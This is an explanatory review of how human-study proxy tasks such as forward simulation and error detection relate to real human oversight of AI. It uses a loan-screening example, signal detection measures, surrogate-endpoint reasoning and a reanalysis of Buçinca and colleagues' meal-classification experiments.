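# Which proxy tasks in human studies predict successful oversight of AI

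## Oversight, proxy tasks and how each is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and it is becoming an ordinary part of skilled work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes domain experts whose job is shifting from doing a task to overseeing an AI that does it.

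Many studies test whether an aid, such as an explanation of the AI's output or a new interface, makes people better overseers. Watching overseers do their real job is slow and expensive, so researchers often give participants a simpler task instead. Participants may be asked to predict the AI's output, predict how it would change, check a plan, or spot errors in outputs prepared in advance. Each of these is a *proxy task*, and the real job it stands in for is the *target task*. A proxy task is useful to the extent that the aids that improve performance on it also improve performance on the target task, a property called *predictive validity*. Researchers can't assume that a proxy task has this property. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results on a proxy task did not predict results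 on the matching real decision.

### What oversight is and when it works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that grew out of a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity whose goal is to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, calls oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). By either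 definition, someone who understands an AI system perfectly but still lets its bad decisions through is not overseeing it effectively.

The remaining definitions use the example of a bank that screens loan applications with an AI. The AI reads the form and the applicant's credit record and recommends approval or rejection, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Such arrangements exist, and *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied the human's role in consumer credit decisions like these.

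Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the officer could reduce harm. She could take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence (handover). She could identify bad recommendations and override them (error detection). Or she could rely on the AI where it is right and correct it where it is wrong (synergy), up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. Error detection, the form that most proxy tasks try to capture, works only under three conditions:

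- The errors have to be detectable. If the AI has read an annual salary as a monthly one and the officer's screen does not show the payslip, no amount of skill will reveal the mistake.
- The overseer has to be able to detect them, which takes knowledge of lending as well as time and attention.
- Intervening has to have an effect. An officer who spots the error but lacks the authority to override the recommendation changes nothing.

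Strength in one condition cannot make up for failure in another. Proxy tasks mostly test the second, and usually in favourable circumstances, since the researcher has already put the relevant information on the screen and participants don't need a manager's permission to click "wrong". *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four requirements for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control, and fitting intentions. A paid participant in a twenty-minute session probably has more self-control and more fitting intentions than an officer at the end of a long shift.

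The framework also distinguishes kinds of oversight, which differ in how closely they involve individual decisions. In real-time oversight, the officer corrects one file. In systemic oversight, a developer, for example, tracks how the model performs over many files and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Most proxy tasks stand in for real-time oversight, though asking people whether a whole model is faulty comes closer to systemic oversight.

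### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the usual classification of tests for explanations, sorting them by who takes part and what they do.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation, the least demanding level, involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property that supposedly makes a model understandable, such as how many facts about an applicant the bank's model uses. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. For example, online volunteers might predict what the loan AI will recommend. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests people within the real application, ideally domain experts on the exact task, though Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow experts on a shortened or partial version of it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues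 came close to this last level with an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness.

The term "proxy tasks" has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for the level of evaluation that involves no people. Buçinca and colleagues, like many researchers since, use it for simplified tasks that people do, which is what it means from here on.

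The reasons for using simplified tasks are largely practical. Experts are hard to recruit, especially ones who did not help build the tool, whereas lay participants are plentiful and cost less. Simplified tasks also give researchers control, so a study of explanations under time pressure can vary the time while holding the task's difficulty fixed. Researchers have not settled how far a task can be simplified before it stops reflecting the real job, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed among the field's open problems.

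Few papers on explainable AI report any evaluation with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting that people had taken part in a test. Of those, 237 were on topic, and 128 (0.7% of all the papers collected) reported some kind of human evaluation.

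That figure is probably too low. Suh and colleagues searched for words like "user" or "human" next to "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". They left out "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but none of the other phrases. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with users. But they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 papers they found asked participants something like "do you think this is explainable?", and some relied on only two or three experts. Few of these evaluations probably measured anything like errors caught on a real job.

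### Four proxy tasks on one example

Any of the four tasks may include some account of the AI's behaviour. An *explanation* is any information about why an AI system produced its output, in terms a person can understand. A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For example, steady income might get a large positive number and a missed payment a negative one. A *reasoning trace* is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer.

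For the loan-screening AI, the four tasks look like this:

| Proxy task | What the participant sees | What the participant is asked | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new application, after studying earlier ones with the AI's recommendations and explanations | Will the AI recommend approval or rejection? | Matching the AI's actual recommendation, even where the AI is wrong |
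| Counterfactual prediction | An application, the AI's recommendation and explanation, and an edited copy with, say, a lower income | What will the AI recommend for the edited copy? | Matching the AI's actual recommendation on the edited copy |
| Plan validation | A plan the AI has drawn up but not started: which records to pull, which cut-offs to apply, which letters to send | Would this plan meet the bank's goal safely? | Agreeing with a verdict the researcher has already established |
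| Error detection | A finished recommendation with the application, or a sample of one model's recommendations | Is this recommendation, or this model, faulty? | Flagging what is faulty and passing what is sound |

Forward simulation and counterfactual prediction both test *simulatability*, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when its explanations are available. Participants score by predicting the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the bank's AI wrongly rejects nurses because their pay varies from month to month, a participant scores by predicting "reject", whether or not she notices the mistake.

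Researchers run these tests differently. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, participants predict the output for the same input that the explanation describes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that many explanations then reveal the answer. LIME, a common feature-attribution method, shows the model's predicted probability, so participants only have to read it off. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of examples and test participants on another. They also changed the counterfactual test. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked people what would have to change for the model to give a different output, whereas Hase and Bansal supply the edited input and ask for the output, which is easier to run and score at scale. When the explanation is a reasoning trace, a researcher can also edit one of the steps and ask,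 for example, what the AI would recommend if its third step had treated the old debt as paid off.

In plan validation, participants judge a plan before it is carried out, so they have to predict its consequences and compare them with a goal. For the bank's AI, this takes some knowledge of lending rules. The researcher also needs a reliable verdict on each plan, either from running it or from experts.

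"Error detection" describes both a proxy task and an oversight outcome, so although it looks like the closest proxy for oversight, the resemblance can mislead. In the proxy task, a researcher prepares a set of recommendations, often with planted faults, and tells participants to judge them. In real oversight, a loan officer, for example, is deciding applications. Nobody warns her that the next recommendation may be wrong, and faults turn up at whatever rate the AI makes them. She has to notice a fault in the middle of other work and then change the decision. Buçinca and colleagues argue more generally that proxy tasks force people to pay attention to the AI, whereas in real work people choose whether and how much to attend to it.

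Oversight is harder to distinguish from a proxy task when checking the AI is the whole job. Faas and colleagues had participants oversee an AI that graded student tests, with 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants knew they were looking for errors, as in a proxy task, but the AI grader had made the errors itself and the time pressure resembled that of a real job.

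### Measures

For the two prediction tasks, the standard measure of an explanation's worth is the *simulation gain*:

simulation gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without them

Hase and Bansal measured how much explanations improved each participant's predictions of a model's output. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. If a participant's accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, the gain would be 8 percentage points. Without the first round, the researchers couldn't separate what she learned from the explanations from what she could have guessed from the examples alone.

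It would also reflect what she knows about loans. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of applications. An experienced officer who ignores the AI and gives the correct answer every time will predict the AI's answers with 90% accuracy. Hase and Bansal guard against this by balancing the test set so that the model is right on half the items and wrong on the other half. The same strategy then scores only 50%. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a participant who scores 70% on a balanced set must have predicted at least 40% of the AI's errors, because a perfect score on the other half of the items contributes only 50 percentage points.

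Error detection needs two numbers, because a reviewer can go wrong in two directions. Following the definitions in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a *hit* is the rejection of a faulty output and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a correct one:

hit rate = faulty outputs rejected / all faulty outputs

false-alarm rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing people's skill with AI tools, points out that a test that scores only hits therefore rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

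Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from suspicion. In this model every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Faulty outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything above a cut-off of her own. *Sensitivity*, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written c, is how far her cut-off lies from the midpoint between them:

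d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the reviewer rejects readily. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this model to how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. For unfair outputs, the researcher has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits.

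Accuracy alone can't show how well a reviewer tells good recommendations from bad, as an example adapted from OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates. Two reviewers each judge 100 loan recommendations, of which 50 are faulty. Anna rejects 42 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones, while Ben rejects 49 and 25. Both have a d' of about 2, which means they tell good recommendations from bad equally well, even though Anna is right 84% of the time and Ben 74%. Their accuracy differs because Ben is more inclined to reject, with a c of about −1 against Anna's 0. An interface could make Anna as inclined to reject as Ben without improving her ability to spot faulty recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how an AI's recommendation can shift the amount of evidence an analyst considers sufficient.

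The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and real data often depart from that. They also fail when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, which happens often in short tests, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11. It adjusts false alarms in the same way.

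On the real job, researchers can compute the same two rates, but an oversight outcome also includes the final decisions and the time they took. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report proposals to measure the AI system's performance with and without oversight, and the time to resolve a problem. Final results depend heavily on the *base rate*, here the share of recommendations that are faulty. The ideal cut-off depends on it too. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than

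(share of sound outputs / share of faulty outputs) × (stakes on a sound output / stakes on a faulty one)

where the stakes are the value of judging that kind of output correctly plus the cost of misjudging it. With equal stakes, the threshold is 1 in a test where half the items are faulty. In a bank where 5% are faulty, it is 19.

Suppose Anna uses the same cut-off at that bank as in the test, and every rejection reverses the AI's recommendation. In 1,000 applications, she corrects 42 of the 50 faulty recommendations but overturns 152 of the 950 sound ones. This leaves the bank with 160 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had used the AI alone. With the same sensitivity and the ideal cut-off, there would be about 40 wrong decisions.

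## When a proxy score could forecast oversight: the theoretical arguments

The test ranked Anna and Ben correctly, since with the same cut-offs Anna would also make fewer wrong decisions at the bank. But the bank would do better with the AI alone than with either of them, and their test scores don't show this. So a proxy can predict which person will oversee an AI better without predicting whether either of them will improve on the AI alone.

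### Three senses of "predicts"

A researcher who says that a proxy task predicts oversight could mean any of these:

- **It ranks aids.** If people score higher on the proxy with one explanation or interface than with another, they also oversee better with it.
- **It ranks people.** Individuals who score higher on the proxy are better overseers.
- **It gives the level.** A proxy score translates into an amount of real performance. For example, people who score 80% on the proxy catch about 60% of the AI's errors on the job.

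An interface designer mostly needs a proxy that ranks aids. An employer choosing reviewers needs one that ranks people, and a regulator deciding whether oversight is good enough needs one that predicts how well oversight will perform.

Testing each claim requires different data. To check whether a proxy ranks people, a researcher can have one group do both tasks with a single interface and correlate the scores. To check whether it ranks aids, the researcher has to randomly assign people to several aids and measure both outcomes for each aid. Because the unit of evidence is then the aid, extra participants make each comparison more precise but don't add comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues tested two types of explanation, so a worthless proxy would match the real task's ranking by chance half the time. With five types, it would match the whole ranking only 1 time in 120. They also recruited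 participants separately for the proxy task and the real task, so their data can't be used to test whether the proxy ranks people.

Forecasting the level is harder still. It requires taking both measures under the conditions of the real job, including its share of faulty outputs, and then checking that the relationship holds elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and performance on the real task in each cell. Researchers could use it to learn which simplified tasks suit which jobs. They warned that the table would be expensive, because filling each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

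Medical researchers have a similar problem with *surrogate endpoints*, which are early measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surrogates that predict how individual patients will do from those that predict what a treatment will do. In breast cancer, a complete response means that drugs given before surgery have left no detectable invasive tumour. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had 0.44 times the rate of later events such as relapse. But complete responses were nearly useless for ranking treatments, because a treatment's effect on them accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

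Confounding is one reason this can happen. Patients with milder disease tend both to respond and to survive, whatever drug they get. Similarly, attentive participants are probably good at both predicting an AI and catching its errors. The two scores would then correlate even if an explanation improved only prediction.

### Knowing the truth and knowing the AI

The two prediction tasks can even rank people in the wrong order. Suppose an AI answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. Two new reviewers, Person A and Person B, take a forward-simulation test and then oversee the AI on the same cases.

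Person A knows the right answer to every case but nothing about the AI. Her best guess is always that the AI will give the right answer, so she correctly predicts 80 of its 100 answers. As an overseer, she compares each answer with the truth and catches all 20 errors, so all 100 final decisions are correct.

Person B knows exactly how the AI works but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. She correctly predicts all 100 answers. This doesn't help her oversee the AI, because its answers are already on her screen. Her best policy is to accept everything, so she catches none of the 20 errors and 80 decisions are correct. If she rejected 20 answers at random instead, she would on average fix 4 errors and spoil 16 correct answers, leaving 68 correct decisions.

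Balancing the test set, as Hase and Bansal do, widens the gap by lowering Person A's prediction score to 50% while Person B's stays at 100%. Balancing removes the credit for knowing the subject, even though Person A is a good overseer because of that knowledge.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) provide a general framework for such cases in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They sorted the measures used in 32 papers by whether each one tests people's knowledge of the true answers, the AI's answers, or the AI's errors. In a yes/no task, someone who knows any two of these can work out the third. If the AI says "yes" and the reviewer knows that it is wrong, the true answer must be "no". With more than two possible answers, she would know that the AI's answer is wrong but not which answer is right.

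The four proxy tasks test different knowledge:

| Proxy task | Knowledge it mainly tests | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What the AI answers | Predicts 80 of 100 | Predicts all 100 |
| Counterfactual prediction | What the AI answers when the case changes | Predicts about 80%, if the AI errs equally often on edited cases | Predicts all |
| Plan validation | What the plan would lead to, and whether that meets the goal | Does well, if she also knows the plan's consequences | Has no basis for a verdict |
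| Error detection | Whether an answer is wrong, which requires the truth or good clues to it | Catches all 20 with no false alarms | Catches none |

Plan validation fits only partly into the framework of Chen and colleagues, which covers classification. Validating a plan also requires some knowledge of the AI if the AI might depart from the plan. Judging a whole model, rather than a single answer, requires knowing both how the model reaches its answers and whether that is a sensible way to reach them.

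Most explanation methods compute explanations from the model alone. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations can help people predict the AI, but once people can see the AI's answer, the explanations can't help them find its errors unless those people have some knowledge of the subject. The example is an alien who reads no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the AI associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the text is really about sports.

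People have background knowledge, and an explanation can prompt them to use it. If a model that predicts reoffending relies on a defendant's race, or treats more education as a sign of risk, a reviewer may rightly suspect its answer. Such suspicion can also be mistaken. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model used the word "Chicago" to judge whether a review was fake. The word was informative because the fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the neighbourhood. A reviewer who thought the word was irrelevant and rejected answers that relied on it would have rejected some good ones.

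### When knowing the AI's weaknesses helps

Someone like Person A hardly needs an AI, except to save time. Real overseers usually know part of the truth and can't check everything, so it helps them to know where the AI makes mistakes.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors fall in a recognisable group of 25 cases, such as applicants with irregular income, and that Person A has time to check only 25 cases. If she picks them at random, she catches 5 errors on average. If she knows that errors are concentrated in this group and checks it instead, she catches 15.

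Knowing which group of cases the AI is weak on can help even someone who can't check any case perfectly. The AI is right on only 10 of the 25 cases in that group. An officer who is right 70% of the time on her own would get 17 or 18 of them right, so she should decide those cases herself. On the other 75 cases the AI is right 93% of the time, so she should accept its answers. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) formalises this choice. For each kind of case, the person should ignore the AI if her own expected loss is lower than the AI's, and otherwise use its answer.

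They taught people such rules before a task. The training raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% when the task was spotting traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, and showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without the training, made them less accurate. An earlier study by the same group used a simulated AI and asked participants to describe the regions where it was weak, which the researchers knew. Only half described them accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. This is some evidence that knowledge of an AI's errors predicts who will perform better with it, though more careful participants might be better at both describing the regions and doing the task.

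In three experiments reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some had an AI they believed to be 90% accurate, and some of these also saw its accuracy on two groups of cases where it did poorly. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people correct more of the AI's failures in those groups and by leading them to rely on it more elsewhere. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could supply a better answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

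This is different from what forward simulation measures. Person B can predict every one of the AI's answers without knowing that it is weak on irregular incomes, because finding that out requires comparing its answers with the truth. A software developer debugging a model can make that comparison herself. She already knows the right answers, so an explanation that helps her understand the model also helps her understand its errors. What she lacks is knowledge of how the model behaves. A prediction task tests for that knowledge, so her score on it is more likely to forecast how well she will debug the model.

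### The value of an explanation for a decision

If the value of understanding the AI depends heavily on the job, it makes sense to specify the job first. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define an explanation's value as the improvement it allows in a specified decision. They criticise evaluations that test whether people can predict a model's output, because these tests don't specify what the explanation is for.

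A decision task in their framework has a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and a utility u(a, s), which scores action a when the true state is s. The decision-maker doesn't know the state, but she may receive a *signal*, meaning any information that bears on it. The framework compares her with an ideal agent who knows how signals and states go together and always picks the action with the highest expected utility:

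R(V) = average, over the values v of signal V, of the highest expected u(a, s) achievable given v

R(∅) = the highest expected u(a, s) achievable with no signal

value of information = R(V) − R(∅)

From these they derive three quantities:

theoretic value = R(case information) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(case information) − R(human decisions without the explanation)

behavioural value = people's average utility with the explanation − their average utility without it

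The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the facts of each case. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. Calculating it involves giving an ideal agent those decisions as a signal. Only the behavioural value, which an experiment measures, counts as an oversight outcome.

In the 100-case example, half of the true answers are "yes", the AI's errors are spread evenly over both answers, and each correct decision has a utility of 1. With no signal, the ideal agent can do no better than give the same answer every time, so R(∅) is 0.50. If the case files settle the truth, R(case information) is 1.00 and the theoretic value is 0.50. If reviewers who see the AI's answers without explanations get 82 cases right, with their errors also evenly spread, the human-complementary value is 1.00 − 0.82 = 0.18. If reviewers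 with explanations get 86 right, the behavioural value is 0.04, or 22% of the available improvement. The explanations might also raise reviewers' accuracy at predicting the AI from 70% to 95%, but the calculation doesn't include that 25-point simulation gain.

Utilities can weight some errors more heavily than others. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that ideal use of each patient's information would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from making the best single choice for all patients.

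They also prove that an explanation does not help the ideal agent. Explanations are usually computed from the case and the AI's answer, so someone who has both and can use them perfectly learns nothing new. Such explanations can therefore help people only because people are imperfect, for instance when highlighting a word saves them the effort of finding it. The proof assumes that the person can see everything the AI saw. If the officer's screen doesn't show the payslip, an explanation revealing that the AI read an annual salary as a monthly one could help even an ideal agent.

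Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments to show how the framework explains mixed results. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did this poorly without help, so they had a lot to gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Random highlights contain no information about the AI's reasoning, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with understanding the AI. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, so the framework would have predicted before the study that they would make little difference. They changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

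The framework requires someone to specify the utility. If people disagree about the stakes, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value over a range of scoring rules and taking the worst case. Considerations that nobody wrote down are harder to handle. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* gave the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. She might approve the loan for that reason, and a score based on repayment would count the explanation as harmful. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover wrongly specified decision problems. This matters especially for oversight, because organisations often put a person in charge to catch what the formal objective leaves out.

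### The surrogate-endpoint test

Guo and colleagues' framework measures an explanation's value directly. To replace that measurement with a proxy score, a researcher needs a reason to think that the score captures the explanation's effect. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for this in clinical trials. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe it, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture all of the treatment's effect on that outcome. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment should tell nothing more:

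P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Prentice also required that a treatment effect on the surrogate bring about an effect on the outcome.

For oversight, the treatment is the explanation or interface, the surrogate is the proxy score, and the outcome might be the share of errors caught. Suppose that with an old interface, half of the reviewers score high on the proxy. High scorers catch 70% of the AI's errors and low scorers 40%, for an average of 55%. A new interface raises the share of high scorers to 80%. If the test holds, high scorers still catch 70% and low scorers 40%, so the average rises to 64%.

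But suppose the new interface also makes the AI look more trustworthy, so that high scorers catch only 50% and low scorers 35%. The average falls to 47%. The new interface improved proxy scores, and people with higher scores caught more errors under both interfaces, yet oversight got worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, and won approval. Later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

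Prentice's test is hard to apply. It requires both measures from the same people, and doing the proxy task first might change how they do the real one. It also compares people who got the same score with different interfaces, and they may not be alike. Someone who scores high despite a poor interface is probably more skilled than someone who needed a good one. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, cite this kind of problem as a reason researchers seldom use the test. Passing the test also supports conclusions only about groups. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs an example in which the criterion holds and the surrogate paradox still occurs for individuals.

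The usual alternative is to check across many trials whether effects on the surrogate correlate with effects on the outcome, as in the breast-cancer data. This method also has trouble separating good surrogates from bad ones. Sasieni and colleagues simulated cancer-screening trials in which the stage at diagnosis accounted for either all or none of screening's effect on deaths. The correlation between screening's effects on stage and on deaths was 0.61 for the perfect surrogate and 0.41 for the useless one, a small difference to judge a surrogate by. They conclude that the case for a surrogate should rest on causal reasoning backed by studies of each step.

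A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome it stands in for. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed once explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis, when more treatments were available after progression, they explained 46%. A proxy validated with highlighted words may likewise fail for reasoning traces, which are longer and can be more persuasive.

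### Proxies for screening and diagnosis

The best defence of proxy tasks is that they can be useful without forecasting real performance precisely. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants to predict an AI's classification of 20 time series, in a setting where outside knowledge was no help. It concedes that success on such tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to the performance of a human-AI team, but calls predicting the AI's decisions "a minimal requirement". On this view, forward simulation is a cheap way to screen explanations. If an explanation doesn't help people predict the AI even under ideal conditions, there is no point in paying professionals such as loan officers to try it.

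Overseers don't need to be able to predict the AI, since Person A catches every error without being able to predict any of them. An aid can also work without helping people predict the AI. A link to the applicant's payslip, for example, could help an officer catch errors even if she learns nothing about the AI from it. But an explanation that is supposed to work by conveying the AI's rule plausibly does have to help people predict the AI. If they can't use the rule to do that, they probably haven't learned it, and any benefit must come from something else.

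Even there, a filter is only useful if it passes good aids more often than bad ones. Suppose 4 of 20 candidate explanations would improve oversight, and the filter passes 3 of those 4 and 8 of the other 16. The researchers run 11 expensive studies instead of 20, lose one good explanation, and raise the share of good ones among those they test from 20% to 27%. If the filter passes half of each group, the share stays at 20%, and they could have saved as much money by choosing 10 explanations at random. To tell which case they are in, they need results on real tasks for many explanations. Sasieni and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in cancer screening, where by the time there are enough trials to validate the surrogate, there are also enough to show whether screening saves lives. They recommend running trials that use a promising surrogate alongside studies that test it.

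Guo and colleagues' framework offers another easy way to screen explanations, this one tied to the real decision. Researchers can estimate an explanation's theoretic value from existing data, without participants, and its human-complementary value from people working without explanations. If either value is small, the explanation can't help much, however well people can predict the AI with it.

The case for using proxies to diagnose failures is stronger, since explaining a failure doesn't require forecasting it. Suppose a new explanation fails to improve loan decisions. If officers can't predict the AI's outputs either, the explanation probably didn't convey what it was meant to. If they can predict the outputs but can't identify the AI's errors in a separate test, they may not know enough about lending to judge what they have understood. If they identify errors in the test but don't correct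 them at work, the cause may be their attention, workload or authority. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure the proxies and the real outcome together.

Even then, the diagnosis requires some assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that when the AI's answer is visible, recognising its errors might help people make better decisions, or people might recognise the errors because they have already worked out the right answer. Both would produce the same scores. An experimenter could distinguish them by telling a random half of the officers where the AI tends to fail and seeing whether their decisions improve.

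## Experiments that pair a proxy task with a real decision

Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known experiments that measure both a proxy and the decision it stands in for. They built two versions of a task in which an AI decides from a photograph of a meal whether fat makes up at least a certain percentage of the meal's nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI's answers and made a quarter of them wrong.

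The study compared two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the AI considered similar. Rule-based explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the main nutrients. Either kind could reveal a mistake by the AI. In one case, the examples showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, but the photograph was of churros with chocolate. In another, the list included avocado and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

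In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions on 24 meals. They saw the explanations and each meal's true fat content, so that the task would test their understanding of the AI rather than of nutrition. In the real task, 102 people judged the same meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half of the meals and rules for the other half.

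| Measure | With examples | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions where the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Real task: correct decisions where the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions where the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI after the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the AI during the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
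| Preferred this AI after the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this AI after the real task | 37% | 63% |

Recommendations raised accuracy on the real task from 46% to 68%, and adding explanations raised it to 74%. The AI alone would have scored 75%.

### What the proxy missed

The two explanation types differed significantly on only one performance measure, the share of correct decisions when the AI was wrong. The gap was 15 percentage points, and the test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26 points. The proxy results did not show this gap, even on the items where the explanation was wrong.

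The proxy task therefore failed to show a difference in performance, but it didn't show the opposite difference, since its results never put rules above examples. Neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy. Weighting the real-task scores by how often the AI was right gives about 74% with examples and 73% with rules. Opinions did reverse, as people trusted and preferred the AI with examples in the proxy task and the AI with rules in the real one.

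Later papers can make the two findings hard to tell apart. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) write in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that Buçinca and colleagues found that proxy-task results could not predict the results of studies with real decisions. This is close to the original abstract, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the proxy task pointed to the wrong explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites the same experiments only for a more cautious point about team performance, which the data support.

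Because the task was yes/no, people who decided correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its recommendation, so the hit rate was 63% with examples and 48% with rules. The false-alarm rates, for rejecting correct recommendations, were 22% and 19%. Treating each set of averages as a single reviewer gives a d' of about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with rules, and a c of about 0.2 and 0.5. People with examples were apparently somewhat better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and also more willing to reject. Which type of explanation leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on only 5% of meals and people had behaved the same way, they would have decided correctly 79% of the time with rules and 77% with examples. That reversal depends on the 3-point difference in false-alarm rates, which could be noise.

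Under the surrogate-endpoint criterion, if examples and rules produce the same distribution of proxy scores, they should also produce the same rate of error-catching. The observed rates differed by 15 points, and the proxy captured none of that difference. This is strong evidence against the proxy but does not strictly refute it, because two groups can have the same average score with different distributions, and the proxy scores and the decisions came from different samples.

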